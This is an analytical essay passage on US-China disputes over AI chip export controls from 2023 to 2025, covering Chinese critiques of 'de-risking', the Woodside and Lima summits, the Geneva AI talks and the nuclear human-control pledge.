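One Chinese answer was that de-risking is decoupling under another name. Jian Junbo, a scholar of Europe at Fudan University, argued that the new term marked no real shift in European policy. According to a summary by CSIS's translation project, he added that the term may be more dangerous for China than "decoupling" because it makes controls sound like a reasonable response to risk, which appeals to governments that disagree about how threatening China is.

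The first half of this argument is wrong about the economic relationship as a whole, because the two countries had just traded more than ever before. Americans who did want decoupling also distinguished it from de-risking. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, complained in a Brookings collection of responses to Sullivan that de-risking was insufficient and decoupling essential. The Chinese description is much closer to the truth for advanced chips, since a Chinese AI company that may not buy them has been cut off from that market even if other trade continues. Jian's point about the word's appeal is harder to test. Japan and the Netherlands did adopt chip controls in 2023, but Washington had been pressing the Dutch for years before European leaders began to talk of de-risking.

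A second argument was that the "small yard" has no fixed limits. In August 2023 Biden restricted American investment in some Chinese technology companies. The Xinhua writer Wang Bowen (2023), in *Biden's "small yard and high fence" strategy will end in disaster*, called this the latest move in the strategy and traced the phrase to a 2018 proposal by Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America. According to China Daily's Chinese-language account, under her proposal Washington would guard a few technologies tied directly to national security more tightly and could reopen other high technology to China. Yellen and Sullivan promised to keep the yard small, but they didn't offer to reopen anything.

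Some Chinese commentators wanted clear limits on US restrictions more than they wanted the restrictions removed. *A Shared Understanding of Competition and Cooperation Will Better Serve China-U.S. Relations* (2023), an editorial from the business publication Caixin Global, called on both countries to define where competition and collaboration begin and end. American officials had a practical reason to refuse a permanent line, because companies can engineer their way around a fixed threshold, as Nvidia had done. But if Washington reserves the right to move the threshold, its promise of a "small yard" gives no assurance to those the restrictions shut out.

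The third argument was that Washington was trying to deprive China of its right to development. The party newspaper's *Building "small yard, high fence" will eventually backfire on U.S* (2023) made this accusation in September, prompted by a new Huawei smartphone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Xi made the argument more fully in November. He said China's growth now depends on innovation, so stifling its technology means containing its "high-quality development", the party's term for growth through innovation instead of ever more investment.

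The economic part of this is sound. *All In*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, says Xi's plans for a "digital China" would come into question if the country couldn't make enough chips for its data centres. But Yellen denied only that the policy's purpose was to slow China's development, and a policy can do that without intending to. A country's right to develop also doesn't oblige another country to sell it the means, especially if the two are military rivals. The People's Daily article also made the harm look smaller by presenting the phone as proof that sanctions could not hinder Chinese progress. The two claims are compatible only if the complaint is about what Washington attempted rather than its effect.

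### Yan Xuetong: a prosperous China without power

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, offered a different reading that July, just after Blinken, Yellen and the climate envoy John Kerry had visited Beijing. In *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy*, Meng and Xu-Pan (2023) write that he saw a policy different from straightforward decoupling, in which Washington meant to curb China's high-technology projects and disrupt its research cooperation with other countries, and could do so while the two economies went on trading.

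Yan thought that Americans were sincere, in a limited sense, when they welcomed a prosperous China, by which they meant one with good living standards. He told his interviewers in English that Americans wanted to contain "China's comprehensive power" and had long hoped that China would become "a second Japan". *Efforts to isolate China put technology leaps at risk, academic says* (Ke, Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023) similarly describes the China they wanted as "compliant", rich but militarily weak. Yan added, in China Daily's Chinese text, that the Biden administration avoided the word "containment" and spoke of protecting American interests, but that the two meant the same thing.

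This reading explains more than the claim that de-risking is decoupling renamed, because it accounts for both record trade and tightening chip controls, and under it Yellen's denial of decoupling can be literally true. In a later interview with Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, Yan still held that Washington could not realistically cut itself off from the Chinese economy and that technology was central to the competition.

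Sullivan's account predicts the same pattern, however. He said the controls protected the military balance, whereas Yan said they held down China's overall national power, including its economic strength. AI chips contribute to both military and economic strength. Choosing between the two accounts would require checking whether Washington also restricted technologies that would make China richer or more advanced without making it more dangerous.

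### Talks in Vienna and Malta, and the rules of October

Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Vienna on 10 and 11 May and in Malta on 16 and 17 September. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* for Vienna is one paragraph long and does not mention technology. Neither does its summary of the Malta talks, which lasted more than 12 hours according to China Daily's *China-US consultations exceed 12 hours in Malta*. Beijing Review, a state magazine, reported that Wang said in Malta that nobody could deprive the Chinese people of their legitimate right to development. Rhodium Group notes that one of the US cabinet visits that summer also produced a working group on export controls, where officials could explain their intentions.

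On 17 October the Commerce Department tightened its 2022 chip export rules. It had good evidence that Chinese companies were getting around them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) reports that Nvidia's redesigned A800 was a top seller in China, that iFlytek, a company on the US Entity List, rented restricted chips through cloud providers, and that by one estimate 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in the country. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP had urged the department to lower its limit on data transfer to stop "clever engineering".

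The department dropped that limit altogether, since Nvidia had escaped it by slowing its chips' exchange of data. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the replacement. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, a supplier now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if the chip met either of these conditions:

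1. Its processing score was at least 4,800, the same figure as before.
2. Its score was at least 1,600 and its "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92.

Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 on 826 square millimetres, a density of 6.04, so it meets both tests. The A800 had the same processing power and immediately lost its exemption. The density test deals with the next likely evasion. If Nvidia cut the A100 design in half, each half would score 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so the rule would still cover it. The pieces would escape the rule only at about a third of the original size, and a buyer would then have to connect many more of them. Exporters could ship chips just below these limits to China after notifying officials, unless the officials objected within 25 days.

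The chip controls now also applied to any company headquartered in China, even when a subsidiary elsewhere made the purchase. The department extended licensing to other countries through which chips might reach China, and it put two leading Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List with their subsidiaries. It also extended the controls to older chipmaking machines. Chinese manufacturers had learned to print fine circuits by passing a wafer through such a machine several times, which requires very exact positioning. The Dutch government controlled ASML machines accurate to within 1.5 nanometres. Washington set its new limit at 2.4 nanometres, which, according to Rhodium, covered a model two generations older.

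The department loosened some rules. It exempted many consumer chips, tried to spare plants making older chips, and lifted the limits on US persons for Americans working for companies from allied countries.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the goal of the chip restrictions had not changed, according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). She defined it as limiting China's access to chips "that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", which is wider than Sullivan's test of the military balance. But she also told reporters that most semiconductors would remain unrestricted, the South China Morning Post reported. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023), and called the controls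 "improper", according to Fortune (2023).

### Woodside

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security had set the chip rule to take effect the next day, though *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023), by the American law firm Skadden, gives the date as the 17th. The table compares the American account of the summit with the Chinese one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

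| Subject | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | White House |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | Xi: competition between major countries cannot solve their problems | Biden: the United States and China are in competition |
| Containment | Biden: the United States does not seek to contain or suppress China's development, or to decouple | No such statement |
| Alliances | Biden: the United States does not seek to revitalise them against China | Biden: it will align with allies and partners |
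| Technology | Xi: export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests | Biden: it will take "necessary actions" to protect its security "without unduly limiting trade and investment" |
| AI | A field for cooperation and government talks | Government talks on the risks of advanced systems |

As with the Bali meeting, the assurance that matters most for technology appears only in the Chinese version. This time there is less reason to doubt that Biden said it, because Yellen had said much the same in public seven months earlier. The White House may have left it out because "we do not seek to contain you" would have sounded weak to an American audience, or because Beijing could have cited an official US text when objecting to the next rule.

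Both accounts commit the two leaders, in nearly the same words, to "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship". Beijing still refused to define the relationship by competition, as it had for two years, but it now accepted joint language about managing the competitive part. The two governments also agreed to consult on export controls but described the consultations differently. The American list refers to export control "enforcement", which suggests explaining and policing the rules, while Wang Yi's list refers only to "export control", which leaves room to bargain over them.

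Xi asked for "tangible steps" to lift unilateral sanctions. His reply to de-risking appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), not in the main Chinese readout. According to Wang, Xi said that attempts to suppress China's economy, trade and technology were "creating risks instead of 'de-risking'", and that these actions and the uncertainty they caused had become the biggest risk.

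Xi had some evidence for this. China had responded to the chip controls in 2023 by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, and the American semiconductor industry warned that broad controls would drive customers to other suppliers. Rhodium Group asked whether a cornered Beijing might start using military hotlines as leverage by not answering them in a crisis. But some of these risks came from Beijing's own choices, and Washington could acknowledge the risks of its controls and still think a better-armed China was the greater risk. The argument is about whether the policy is wise and leaves open whether the assurances were sincere.

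Biden did little that evening to reinforce them. Asked whether he trusted Xi, he answered "trust but verify", according to the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). When a reporter raised Chinese military behaviour in the region, he mentioned Australia's new submarines and the Quad, a grouping with Japan, India and Australia, and said that "our actions speak louder than our words". As he was leaving, he agreed that Xi was a dictator. Wang Keju's *China opposes US' limits to its semiconductors* (2023) reports that three weeks later the commerce ministry again accused Washington of overstretching national security, this time in reply to Raimondo.

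### Closing loopholes or enlarging the yard

Washington said the October update closed loopholes, while Beijing saw it as proof that the "small yard" was growing. Washington's description is more accurate for the chips themselves, because the processing threshold stayed at 4,800 and the A800 had given Chinese buyers nearly what the first rule was meant to deny them. It is less convincing for Biren and Moore Threads, because the press release cited their work on advanced chips and unspecified activities contrary to American security but named no military customer.

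Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export rules, told exporters on 6 November that "our policy intent has not changed at all". Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* also reports her saying that experts were studying what to restrict to keep dangerous AI capabilities from China and to "maintain a relative AI advantage" for military and security purposes. If the purpose is a relative advantage, both governments can be right, because the intent can stay the same while the controls expand. Every Chinese advance narrows the advantage, and restoring it means extending the controls to something new. Raimondo expected to update the rules at least once a year.

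Further tightening therefore cannot settle the dispute, because it would follow from either account. In the October rules the department asked for comments on Chinese customers who rent computing power from cloud providers, and Rhodium forecast that controls would creep in that direction. An American official could describe such an extension as closing another loophole, while a Chinese official could say the yard had grown again. Official descriptions do not settle the dispute either. In November 2024 Sullivan was still saying that the controls covered "high-end, high-level capabilities" and were not a broad decoupling, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

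Loosening the controls would be better evidence of their purpose. If they serve a fixed military purpose, Washington should stop restricting products once they no longer matter to it. The exemption for consumer chips was a small example. Sparing China's older chip plants looks like a larger one, but Rhodium attributes it to fear of disrupting electronics supply chains, and a government trying to contain China would have had the same fear.

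Licensing decisions could be a clearer test. Suppose a Chinese hospital group or carmaker offered to let inspectors confirm how it used restricted chips. Approving the sale would give Beijing evidence that Washington's real concern was military use, while refusing it despite reliable inspections would make that explanation much less convincing. The 2023 rules presumed refusal for the most powerful chips regardless of the buyer, but American officials could reply that no inspection regime they trusted yet existed.

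## 2024: the first government talks on AI and the pledge on nuclear weapons

### Geneva

Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to hold government talks on AI. Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed the next steps in Bangkok in January 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). US and Chinese delegations then met in Geneva on 14 May.

American officials told reporters before the talks that they wanted to compare views on the technical risks of advanced systems, expected no agreed results and had ruled out joint research. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," officials said, as quoted in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also planned to raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

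China wanted to discuss US restrictions on AI. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led its delegation. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* translates the Chinese account. In it, China calls for the United Nations to lead the global governance of AI and takes "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure". The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) does not mention the restrictions. It describes an exchange about safety and risk management, and adds that the United States raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", which the Chinese account leaves out.

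Yang's department released the Chinese account on its WeChat blog, a much lower-level outlet than a formal foreign ministry statement. The account also reaffirmed what the two presidents had agreed at Woodside, so Beijing recorded its objection without making it a condition for further talks.

Some Americans blame China's choice of delegates for the meagre result. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts while Beijing sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also describes a mismatch. The published lists of participants support this only in part. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but the science and industry ministries, the economic planning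 agency and the internet regulator also sent people. One of the two American chairs came from the State Department, and the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls, also took part. McGuire may still be right about the individuals, since the lists show participants' institutions but little about their expertise.

McGuire concludes that Beijing treats such talks as a way to get American technology. Another possible explanation is that Chinese officials considered the export controls Washington's main action on Chinese AI, so an agenda without them would have left out the danger that concerned China most. Zhu, a Chinese expert, told China Daily that the channel could reduce misjudgements, but that American suppression of Chinese AI made the dialogue harder. Six days before the meeting, members of the House of Representatives had proposed a law to restrict exports of AI systems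 themselves. A government that simply wanted chips would have made the same complaint. Because Washington had refused in advance to discuss chips, the meeting could not show which explanation was right.

Sullivan (2026) concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but says both sides identified critical risks for further work.

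### Wang and Sullivan in Beijing

Sullivan held talks with Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August. *Readouts of Wang Yi* (Zichen, 2024) prints the Chinese account beside the American one, which is also available as the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024). The two accounts have little in common on technology and the economy.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
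|---|---|---|
| Controls | Wang: the United States should stop suppressing China's economy and technology | Sullivan: it will take "necessary actions" to protect its security "without unduly limiting trade or investment" |
| Limits of national security | Wang: they should be clear and "scientifically defined", above all in the economy | No such statement |
| Equality | Wang: countries should not deal with each other from a position of strength; Sullivan: agrees that the two sides should treat each other equally | No such statement |
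| Decoupling | Sullivan: the United States has no intention of it | No such statement |
| Industrial policy | Wang: complaints of Chinese "overcapacity" are an excuse for protectionism | Sullivan: China's trade policies are unfair and its economic practices are "non-market" |
| AI talks | A second round "at an appropriate time" | Next steps on AI safety and risk |

Sullivan's sentence about controls repeated what Biden had told Xi at Woodside. Washington alone would decide which actions were necessary and which limits on trade were undue, so no Chinese official could show that a particular control had broken the promise. The defined boundaries Wang demanded would have given Beijing a standard for judging American conduct, but Sullivan's reply, at least as the White House published it, didn't offer any.

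The demand for equality also involved more than diplomatic courtesy, though an American official may have thought he was agreeing only to that. Xi explained what China meant by equality when he met Biden in Lima that November, saying that neither country should deprive the other of its right to development "so as to maintain its leading status". Keeping a large lead had been the declared aim of American chip policy since Sullivan's speech of September 2022. If equality rules out holding a rival back to stay ahead, Washington could not have accepted it without changing that policy.

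The second round of AI talks did not take place under Biden. McGuire calls Geneva the only such dialogue his administration held with China.

### How the nuclear statement was negotiated

Meanwhile, the two governments were negotiating about a much narrower issue, human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Since 2022 the United States had promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after the Woodside summit, recounts how Washington tried to get other governments to make a similar commitment. Washington put a clause on nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it because it might have kept some states from signing. Biden's aides hoped for a Chinese commitment at Woodside but got only a plan for Sullivan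 and Wang to keep talking.

Lawfare suggested that Beijing had little to gain, because the United States had already bound itself and China's agreement would not have brought any new American restraint. Distrust may also have made the idea less attractive simply because it came from Washington, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. Sullivan adds that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

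In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China to match the 2022 commitment, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). At a summit on military AI in Seoul that September, about 60 countries endorsed human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

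Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on a single sentence. The White House wrote that they "affirmed" the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Both governments placed the sentence in a passage about AI, although the sentence itself doesn't mention AI.

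The first account of the Lima meeting from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left out what the leaders had said about the risks of AI in general and about caution in military AI. The ministry's spokesperson added both a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which closely follows the American text. The two governments had rarely published such similar accounts of anything involving technology.

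The Lima sentence covers less than either the Seoul text or the American policy. If an AI system analyses radar data and warns a leader of incoming missiles, the American policy requires human involvement in that step because the warning informs the decision. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so a government could automate the warning without breaking the pledge. This narrower wording may have helped Beijing to agree. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan why China had changed its position, he would not explain. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said, according to the White House. "We had this agreement today."

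### Why both governments could accept it

The sentence applied equally to both countries, which suited Beijing, which had spent the year demanding equal treatment. It also required neither country to give up anything it wanted. Sullivan later wrote that it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favour of handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and in Lima he said he saw no imminent risk of anybody doing so. The sentence did not address chips, so Washington kept its controls on them and Beijing continued to object.

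MacCarthy and Schonander go further and doubt that the pledge was an agreement in the usual sense. In their view, each government kept humans in control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons and would have done so whatever the other did, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. If that is right, the pledge worked because neither side had to trust the other. But it revealed very little about American intentions towards Chinese technology, since a government determined to hold China back would have made it just as readily as a benign one.

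Keeping humans in control would have required China to give up just as little in November 2023, when it declined, so the small size of the concession does not explain why agreeing on a single sentence took more than a year. Sullivan's point about Russia helps explain the delay, and China may also have seen value in withholding something the United States visibly wanted. Sullivan thought the main benefit was that the two governments had agreed on anything at all in this area. He told reporters that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would never reach "a meeting of the minds".

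The pledge's most serious limit is that neither government can check whether the other is keeping it. Sullivan writes that missiles and warheads have signatures that outsiders can detect, but that counting algorithms, or discovering everything one of them can do, is far harder. An inspector would need access to the software of a nuclear command system, which either military would be extremely reluctant to show a rival, and the owner could change the software after the inspector left. The text also leaves "human control" undefined, so it is unclear whether a president with only a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would count as being in control. The pledge isn't legally binding either. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would honour it, Sullivan answered that the incoming team had given no assurances about anything.

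The lack of verification matters less for the nuclear pledge than it would for an agreement to limit AI development, where the side that cheated might pull ahead. A government that broke the nuclear pledge would gain little and would risk an accidental nuclear war.

### What Xi and Biden said about technology in Lima

The presidents otherwise repeated their earlier positions on technology. Xi listed China's right to development as one of four "red lines", along with Taiwan, human rights and China's political system. He said that "small yard, high fences" was unworthy of a major country. He also warned that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another", much the same complaint he had made in Bali two years earlier. In its readout, the White House again reserved the right to take "necessary actions" on technology, and Sullivan told reporters that the administration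 would support its controls "until the end of this term".

The Chinese record of Biden's assurances did change between Woodside and Lima. After Woodside, the foreign ministry reported him saying that the United States did not seek to contain China's development. After Lima, it reported that he repeated the five noes and added that he does not see Taiwan policy as a way to compete with China, but it reported no denial of containment. Biden may not have repeated the denial, or the ministry may have stopped finding it worth quoting. That assurance bore most directly on technology, and no other official record of the summits had ever included it.

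### The controls of December 2024

On 2 December, sixteen days after Lima, the Commerce Department issued another large set of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools. The rules also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps AI processors supplied with data. They applied to some foreign-made machines bound for China if the machines contained any American chips. The department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. China's commerce ministry counted 136 Chinese organisations among them. Kurtenbach (2024), in *U.S. adds 140 firms to list of Chinese technology companies*, notes that some of the listed companies were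 Chinese-owned businesses in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which may explain the difference.

The bureau said its two main objectives were "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" that could change warfare and "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". It said China was building that ecosystem at the expense of American and allied security.

Washington had a reasonable case for both. The bureau argued that advanced AI could speed up battlefield decisions and make it easier to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and that China's leaders describe chips as critical to military strength. If China diverts civilian technology to its armed forces, a domestic chip industry is also a military asset. Washington had also given fair notice, since Biden promised Xi nothing about chips in Lima and Sullivan said the same day that the controls would continue.

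But the second objective is very hard to reconcile with Yellen's 2023 denial that American measures were designed to stifle China's technological modernisation. Refusing to sell China a chip withholds an American product, but trying to stop China from making its own chips directly interferes with its modernisation, whatever the military reasons. The American government had published this purpose, so Chinese officials no longer had to infer it from the effects of the rules.

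### Beijing's answer

China had expected the controls. On 28 November, after reports that Washington might list as many as 200 Chinese chip companies, the commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" if the United States escalated, according to its *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)*.

The ministry answered the rules within hours. Its spokesperson said that the United States "talks one way and acts another", a phrase Global Times used as the headline of *US talks one way and acts another* (2024). Xi had made this complaint in Lima in almost the same words, and the ministry now applied it to a particular set of rules. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Washington of "maliciously suppressing China's technology progress" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2024* (2024). "Maliciously" is a claim about motive, which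 goes further than objecting to a rule's effects.

These replies did not mention Lima or the nuclear statement. They show that Beijing saw the December rules as part of a familiar pattern, but they are much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders felt Biden had deceived them at the summit. The rules can hardly have surprised Xi, who had predicted such a step to Biden in person.

On 3 December China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and imposed stricter checks on graphite. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) translates the order, which also prohibits all exports of dual-use goods to American military users. Under the order, anyone in any country who passes the banned Chinese materials on to an American buyer can face legal action. The foreign ministry condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction" that same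 day, although Beijing was now using the same method. Beijing also defended the ban much as Washington defends its own controls. In *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)* (2024), China's Ministry of Commerce calls it "a reasonable measure" to protect China's security and meet its non-proliferation obligations.

The ban may have mattered more as a message than as an embargo. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* (2024) reports that Chinese antimony shipments had already fallen by 97 percent since Beijing began restricting them in September, and that prices had risen by 200 percent. The ban showed that a phrase like "necessary measures" from the commerce ministry could be followed by action. The State Department replied that the ban only proved the need to de-risk, so each government now cited the other's controls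 as a reason for its own.

Four Chinese industry associations also told their members to be cautious about buying American chips. The semiconductor association called them "no longer safe and reliable", in a statement translated in CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Communist Party controls such associations and treats their coordinated statements as reflecting the leadership's concerns. The warning was about the reliability of supply, as were the conclusions drawn in China after the ZTE ban in 2018.

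Chinese regulators applied similar reasoning to an American chip company. They reopened their approval of its merger because US export controls conflicted with its earlier commitment to be a reliable supplier to Chinese customers, according to WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series of Measures to Counter US Export Restrictions* (2024). The controls had made it illegal for the company to keep that commitment.

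### Why the nuclear pledge lasted

Neither government used the quarrel to disown the nuclear statement. In 2026 McGuire still called it "a sensible and important step", and MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that it might be a model for later understandings. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge's survival is only modest evidence of success, because nothing has tested it and outsiders could not tell if a government had broken it.

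Washington's general assurances were more fragile than the nuclear pledge because they were claims about American motives. Each new export control gave Beijing a reason to doubt them, and the objectives Washington stated in December gave it a stronger one. The nuclear pledge made no claim about motives, so Beijing could keep affirming it while believing the worst about American chip policy.

The pledge may be hard to repeat. McGuire rejects it as a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development, because he thinks Beijing is far less likely to accept such limits while it believes it can catch up. Even among military uses of AI, he considers nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", since he sees no other capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

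## January to November 2025: new AI controls, Chinese retaliation and the Busan truce

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

In January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, the Biden administration issued its last major control on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had mostly governed what Chinese companies could buy. This one governed sales to almost everyone, because a Chinese company that could not import American chips might still buy them through a dealer in a third country or rent them there. Close allies could still buy freely, most other countries faced a limit on the computing power they could import, and China remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced AI models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought that keeping these models' inner workings from adversaries might be one aim Trump shared.

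Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department scrapped the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department still wanted to keep the technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", and that day it also issued three guidance documents directed largely at China.

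The first document concerned Ascend, Huawei's AI chips. An existing American rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids people to use or trade an item covered by US export rules if they know that making or supplying it broke those rules. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) stated that Ascend chips "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". A data-centre operator in Brazil that bought Ascend chips from Huawei might therefore face American penalties, even if no American took part in the sale. The second document warned of consequences for letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and the third told American companies how to stop buyers from diverting their products.

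The department's first announcement went further and said using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American controls. Officials soon changed this to a warning about "risks". Cui Fan, a Beijing professor of trade law who sits on an advisory group for China's commerce ministry, pointed out that the guidance itself had stayed the same. In his account of the year's disputes, translated in Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, he argues that Washington was now trying to reduce demand for Chinese chips and models, in addition to cutting off Huawei's supplies.

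American officials could reply that they were only enforcing earlier rules, since letting customers use illegally made chips would reward the violation. But the guidance also served the department's aim, announced in December 2024, of impairing China's domestic chip industry. Foreign customers who run Ascend chips give Huawei revenue and experience, even if they give the Chinese armed forces nothing directly.

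### CICIR's reading

Within two days, technology researchers at the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations (2025), or CICIR, had published an analysis saying that American containment of Chinese AI had "officially entered the 'Trump 2.0 era'". They argued that Washington would spread American AI around the world while blocking the spread of Chinese AI. They called these two methods 开源 (*kai yuan*), opening up a spring, and 截流 (*jie liu*), damming a stream. The phrase plays on a saying about household budgets, "earn more and spend less", which sounds the same in Chinese. The newsletter Sinocism translates the two terms as "open source" and "diversion", which could mislead a reader into thinking of open-source software.

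This interpretation makes sense of both the repeal and the guidance. The researchers noted that Nvidia and Trump's officials feared Biden's limits would push some countries towards China. If that fear was justified, lifting the limits while warning the same countries away from Huawei could strengthen American companies' position more than the old rule had. The department's announcement, which ended with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance", supports this part of the analysis.

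CICIR also predicted that controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen". But in July Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, and in December it allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. CICIR's researchers had described the new strategy well but underestimated how readily Trump would bargain over individual products.

### The language of winning

American officials often described AI as a race in 2025, and in July the White House titled its national AI plan *Winning the Race*. A country can try to win by investing more at home, without holding its rival back. But export controls work by holding the rival back, so Chinese writers interpret the race language and the controls together.

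In late March the United States added 80 companies, more than 50 of them in China, to its export control list. It accused them of seeking expertise in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes. The Global Times opinion article *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) summed up the American logic as "China must not lead". It linked the listings to DeepSeek's success earlier that year and quoted Lü Xiang, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who saw American "panic" over Chinese progress.

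The article does not examine the military allegations against any of the companies, and its outlet has no official authority. Its argument about leadership is stronger than the evidence it offers, because Washington had said openly since 2022 that it wanted as large a lead as possible.

### The truce in Geneva

The Ascend guidance appeared one day after the two governments announced a truce in their tariff war. On 2 April Trump had imposed a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and when China retaliated he added another 91 percentage points. At talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May, both sides agreed to cancel the 91 points and suspend 24 of the original 34 for 90 days, leaving 10 percent in force. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) described the resulting text as the first joint statement on trade "in many years".

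China quickly accused Washington of "unilateral bullying" over the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). On 19 May the commerce ministry threatened firm measures and said the guidance undermined the consensus reached in Geneva.

According to Geopolitechs' summary of the Geneva statement, the American commitments covered only tariffs, so a new export control did not breach them. But China had also agreed to suspend or cancel the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against American companies since 2 April, and the United States announced a new restriction the next day. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably resent that even if it broke no commitment. The department had to act before the Diffusion Rule took effect on 15 May, which weakens the timing as evidence of a deliberate insult.

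### Export controls become negotiable

Relations worsened again within weeks. In April China had begun to require licences for exports of certain rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. American officials thought China was approving the licences too slowly. On 23 May Washington restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and by the end of the month it had told three makers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers. It also paused licences for sales to China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer.

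Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve qualifying export applications, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. Cui thought this was probably the first time Washington had responded in negotiations to Beijing's concerns about export controls. A year earlier, before the AI talks in Geneva, American officials had said such policies were not up for negotiation.

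Washington's handling of Nvidia's H20 chip reinforced the impression. It had blocked sales of the chip in April. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the government would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the agreement on rare earths. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD would pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China.

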